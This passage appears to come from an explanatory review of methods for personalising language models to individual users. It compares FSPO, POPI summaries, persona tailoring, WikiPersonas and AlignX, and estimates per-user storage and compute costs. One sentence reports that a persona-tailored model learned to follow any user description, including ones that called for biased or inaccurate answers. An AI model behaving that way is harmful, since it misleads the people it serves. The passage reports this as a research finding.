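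In the paper's other test with real people, FSPO predicted a surprisingly high 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 61.7% for preference training on pooled choices. Ryan and colleagues' best method reached only 64% on PRISM, perhaps partly because they had filtered out the easier pairs. Overlap between pairs from the same question may also have raised FSPO's score. If a prompt shows that someone preferred A to B and B to C, the model can infer that they prefer A to C without knowing anything about their taste. The paper's short account doesn't specify whether the researchers kept pairs from the same question apart.

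### Replacing the examples with a trained summary

In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that eight pairs of full replies make a long prompt, about 3,000 tokens for every question. Their method uses one model to summarise a user's choices once and another to write replies from that summary.

The summarising model learns by trial and error. It writes eight different summaries of the same user, and each gets a score for how well it helps the second model favour the reply that the user preferred over the one they rejected. Reinforcement learning then makes the better summaries more likely. In an optional second stage, the researchers train the replying model to use the summaries. Ignoring a small penalty for straying from the original model, the loss splits into three parts:

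$$\mathcal{L} = \text{error of the replying model} + H(\text{choice}\,|\,x) - I(\text{choice};z\,|\,x).$$

The middle term is the uncertainty about the choice given only the question $x$, which no summary can change. The last term is the information that the summary $z$ adds about the choice. A phrase that describes every user equally well adds no such information, although it can still lower the first term if it improves the model's replies.

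Chen and colleagues tested POPI on Singh and colleagues' data with the same small Llama model. Each cell in the table gives the win rate over the model without personal information, followed by the extra tokens per question. The prompts drew on four preference pairs for explanations and reviews and eight for Roleplay.

| Method | Explanations | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no training | 49.3% (3,175) | 53.5% (3,049) | 35.3% (3,021) |
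| Untrained summary | 47.4% (536) | 57.7% (535) | 39.4% (529) |
| Trained summary | 63.8% (53) | 81.0% (321) | 55.4% (200) |
| Examples, replying model trained | 56.1% (3,175) | 89.5% (3,049) | 38.7% (3,021) |
| Trained summary, replying model trained | 64.0% (53) | 88.1% (321) | 70.1% (200) |

Training made the summaries of users in the explanation task about a tenth as long, even though the loss doesn't penalise length. The content also improved. Telling the untrained model to write similarly short summaries left its win rate at 47.5%. Before training, the summaries were much the same for everyone, but afterwards one for a child mentioned simple definitions and one for an expert mentioned technical jargon.

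The method in the fourth row is close to FSPO in design, but it won only 38.7% of the Roleplay comparisons, while Singh and colleagues reported 82.6% for FSPO. Chen and colleagues trained on 20,000 of more than 300,000 samples and used the DPO loss instead of IPO. But plain prompting, which involves no training, also fell from 63.2% to 35.3%, so the evaluation must differ too, perhaps in the wording of the prompts or the instructions to the opposing model. The two papers' win rates are therefore not comparable.

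Chen and colleagues also left out preference training without personalisation, so the gains in the last two rows may again include a general improvement. This is less of a concern for the third row, because the replying model's weights didn't change.

A summary in ordinary language also works with other models. Chen and colleagues gave the same summaries to eight models that had not been used in the training. On explanations, the average win rate was 70.8% with the summaries and 63.1% with the raw examples. The advantage came mainly from the Llama and smaller Mistral models. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw examples (79.4% against 70.9%), and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with either. On Roleplay, the summaries averaged only 52.6%, and the raw examples did worse. Eight choices on scattered topics may not contain much that a summary could preserve.

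The order of training mattered. When the researchers alternated between training the two models, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. When given to the original replying model, these summaries won only 17% of comparisons, because the two trained models had developed a shared code that no other model could use.

### Training with a description in the prompt

Sometimes a user tells the assistant what they want. In an example from *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with ordinary DPO tells a user who doesn't drink to hire a bartender. Standard preference data records which reply was preferred but not why, so it doesn't train a model to adapt to what a user has told it.

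Balepur and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to supply the missing reasons. Given a question and two replies, the model described someone who would prefer the first, and then someone who would prefer the second. A judge model agreed with 91% of these descriptions. Human raters found the people who would prefer the losing reply just as plausible but less common. Balepur and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama with DPO, adding to each prompt a description of someone who would prefer the winning reply. They call this persona tailoring.

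The baseline for the tailored model was a model trained by DPO on the same pairs without descriptions, and both models received the same descriptions at test time. On one set of dialogues, the tailored model won 41% of the comparisons on personalisation and lost 34% when the described user had common needs. For users with less common needs, it won 56% and lost 23%. Ordinary preference training already suits people with common needs, so tailoring helps other users more.

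Eight students also wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated the replies. The tailored model adapted clearly better on one of the two datasets and slightly better on the other. But its training data contained only descriptions it should follow, and it learned to go along with any description, including ones that called for biased or inaccurate answers.

It is harder for a system to work out the description itself. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of active persona inference with 50 famous people, including the politician Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 played each person and chose between pairs of replies, producing 100 pairs per person for training and 100 for testing. Half the questions suited that person's interests, and the other half were questions the famous people would disagree on.

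Training a separate adapter for each person worked much better than prompting Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. But on the divisive questions, an adapter trained for one person was useless for anyone else. The researchers then trained a single adapter on many people's choices, with a description of the person in each prompt, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. GPT-4 wrote each description from a few of the person's preferred replies, without seeing their name.

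The trained model's replies beat those of the original Zephyr 64% of the time with such a description but only 47% without one, so here the gain did depend on information about the person. The original Zephyr with the description beat the original without it 45% of the time. The test had only 100 questions, so these percentages have margins of error of about nine or ten points.

The quality of the description also mattered. Tang and colleagues compared each inferred description with one that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name. Zephyr's descriptions shared barely more words with the right person's reference description than with a random person's (ROUGE-1 of 0.23 against 0.22). The descriptions GPT-4 inferred were somewhat more specific (0.29 against 0.26) and gave better results on new people. SynthesizeMe's personas also lacked specificity.

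### A larger dataset of composite users

More data could make these methods more reliable. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, built AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples, about 94% of them from Reddit. A model scored replies to the same post on up to 90 traits, such as agreeableness or interest in education, and the researchers paired replies that differed clearly.

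Reddit users in the data are anonymous, so the program built a composite "user" for each pair by searching the whole collection for other replies and choices with similar scores and combining 16 of each. A model also compared the two replies in the pair and described someone who would prefer the first. This description reveals part of the answer. With the description alone, the best model identified the preferred reply 91% of the time, compared with about 60% when it had only replies or choices.

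Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In-context alignment puts the persona information in the prompt, much as FSPO does. Preference-bridged alignment first converts that information into a list of traits the user likes or dislikes, and the model bases its reply on that list. The table shows accuracy after training on 7% of the data and on all of it. Only the first column gives results on the kind of data the models were trained on.

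| Method and training data | AlignX | PRISM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context, 7% | 70.9% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| In-context, all | 75.2% | 68.2% | 63.3% |
| Preference-bridged, 7% | 64.8% | 52.4% | 76.6% |
| Preference-bridged, all | 71.1% | 55.9% | 81.7% |

With more data, the in-context version improved on AlignX but got considerably worse on the other two datasets, apparently because it had learned patterns specific to these composite users. The preference-bridged version improved on all three, though it stayed near chance on PRISM. Reducing a user to a list of traits discards information, but it also gives the model fewer quirks of the data to learn.

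Both versions changed their answers when the user changed. Li and colleagues reversed all the choices in the prompt and counted how often the model reversed its own ranking. The trained models did so in 37% to 61% of cases, compared with 3% to 15% for three untrained models. With more examples, the preference-bridged version's accuracy rose from about 54% with two to 59% with 16, while an untrained Mistral model stayed at chance throughout.

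Chen and colleagues also tried POPI on AlignX, where its summaries lost some useful detail. The replying model was trained in both cases, and it reached 74.6% accuracy with raw persona information, at 1,403 tokens per question, and 71.1% with the summaries, at 152 tokens.

### The cost of each persona

Storing Dana's examples as text takes almost no space, but the system has to process them with every question. A separate adapter for Dana avoids those extra tokens, though it takes far more space and has to be trained. The table's storage figures for text are based on an estimate of about four characters per token.

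| Kept for each user | Storage | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | about 12 KB | about 3,000 |
| POPI's summary | 0.2 to 1.3 KB | 53 to 321 |
| Adapter | 6 to 14 MB | none |

The range for adapters comes from *SPRInG* (2026), where a small adapter takes about 6.2 MB, and *User as Engram* (2026), which puts the total for a million users at 14.2 terabytes, or 14.2 MB each.

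Training an adapter takes relatively little computation. A Roleplay pair is about 380 tokens long, so 100 pairs, the number Tang and colleagues used for each person, contain about 38,000 tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it in a prompt, and DPO also runs every pair through the reference model. One pass through the data therefore takes about as much computation as processing 152,000 prompt tokens. Raw examples in the prompt add up to that many tokens after about 50 questions, and a 200-token summary does after about 760. For someone who uses an assistant every day, an adapter would soon require less computation than raw examples, even with several training passes.

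The larger obstacle is data, because few users will label 100 pairs. Jin and colleagues found that separate adapters trained on little data made a shared model's output worse. FSPO needs eight choices from a user, and all users share the same trained model. One training run took eight hours on eight graphics processors. A text summary is also easier to correct than an adapter. If Dana starts drinking again, she can change a line in her summary, whereas her adapter would need new examples and more training.

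A provider could avoid reprocessing the examples by saving the model's internal results for them. But Llama 3.2 3B stores about 57,000 numbers for every token, so 3,000 tokens would take up roughly 340 MB, far more than an adapter. A 53-token summary would take up about 6 MB.

Other designs keep a few learned numbers for each user and share the rest. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers per person, compared with 4.2 million for a full adapter, and roughly halves the training time. The shared part also takes up space, so such designs save storage only with enough users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) calculates that, on one benchmark, its shared design needs less storage than full adapters with 17 or more users, and less than a more compact method of storing each user separately with 95 or more.
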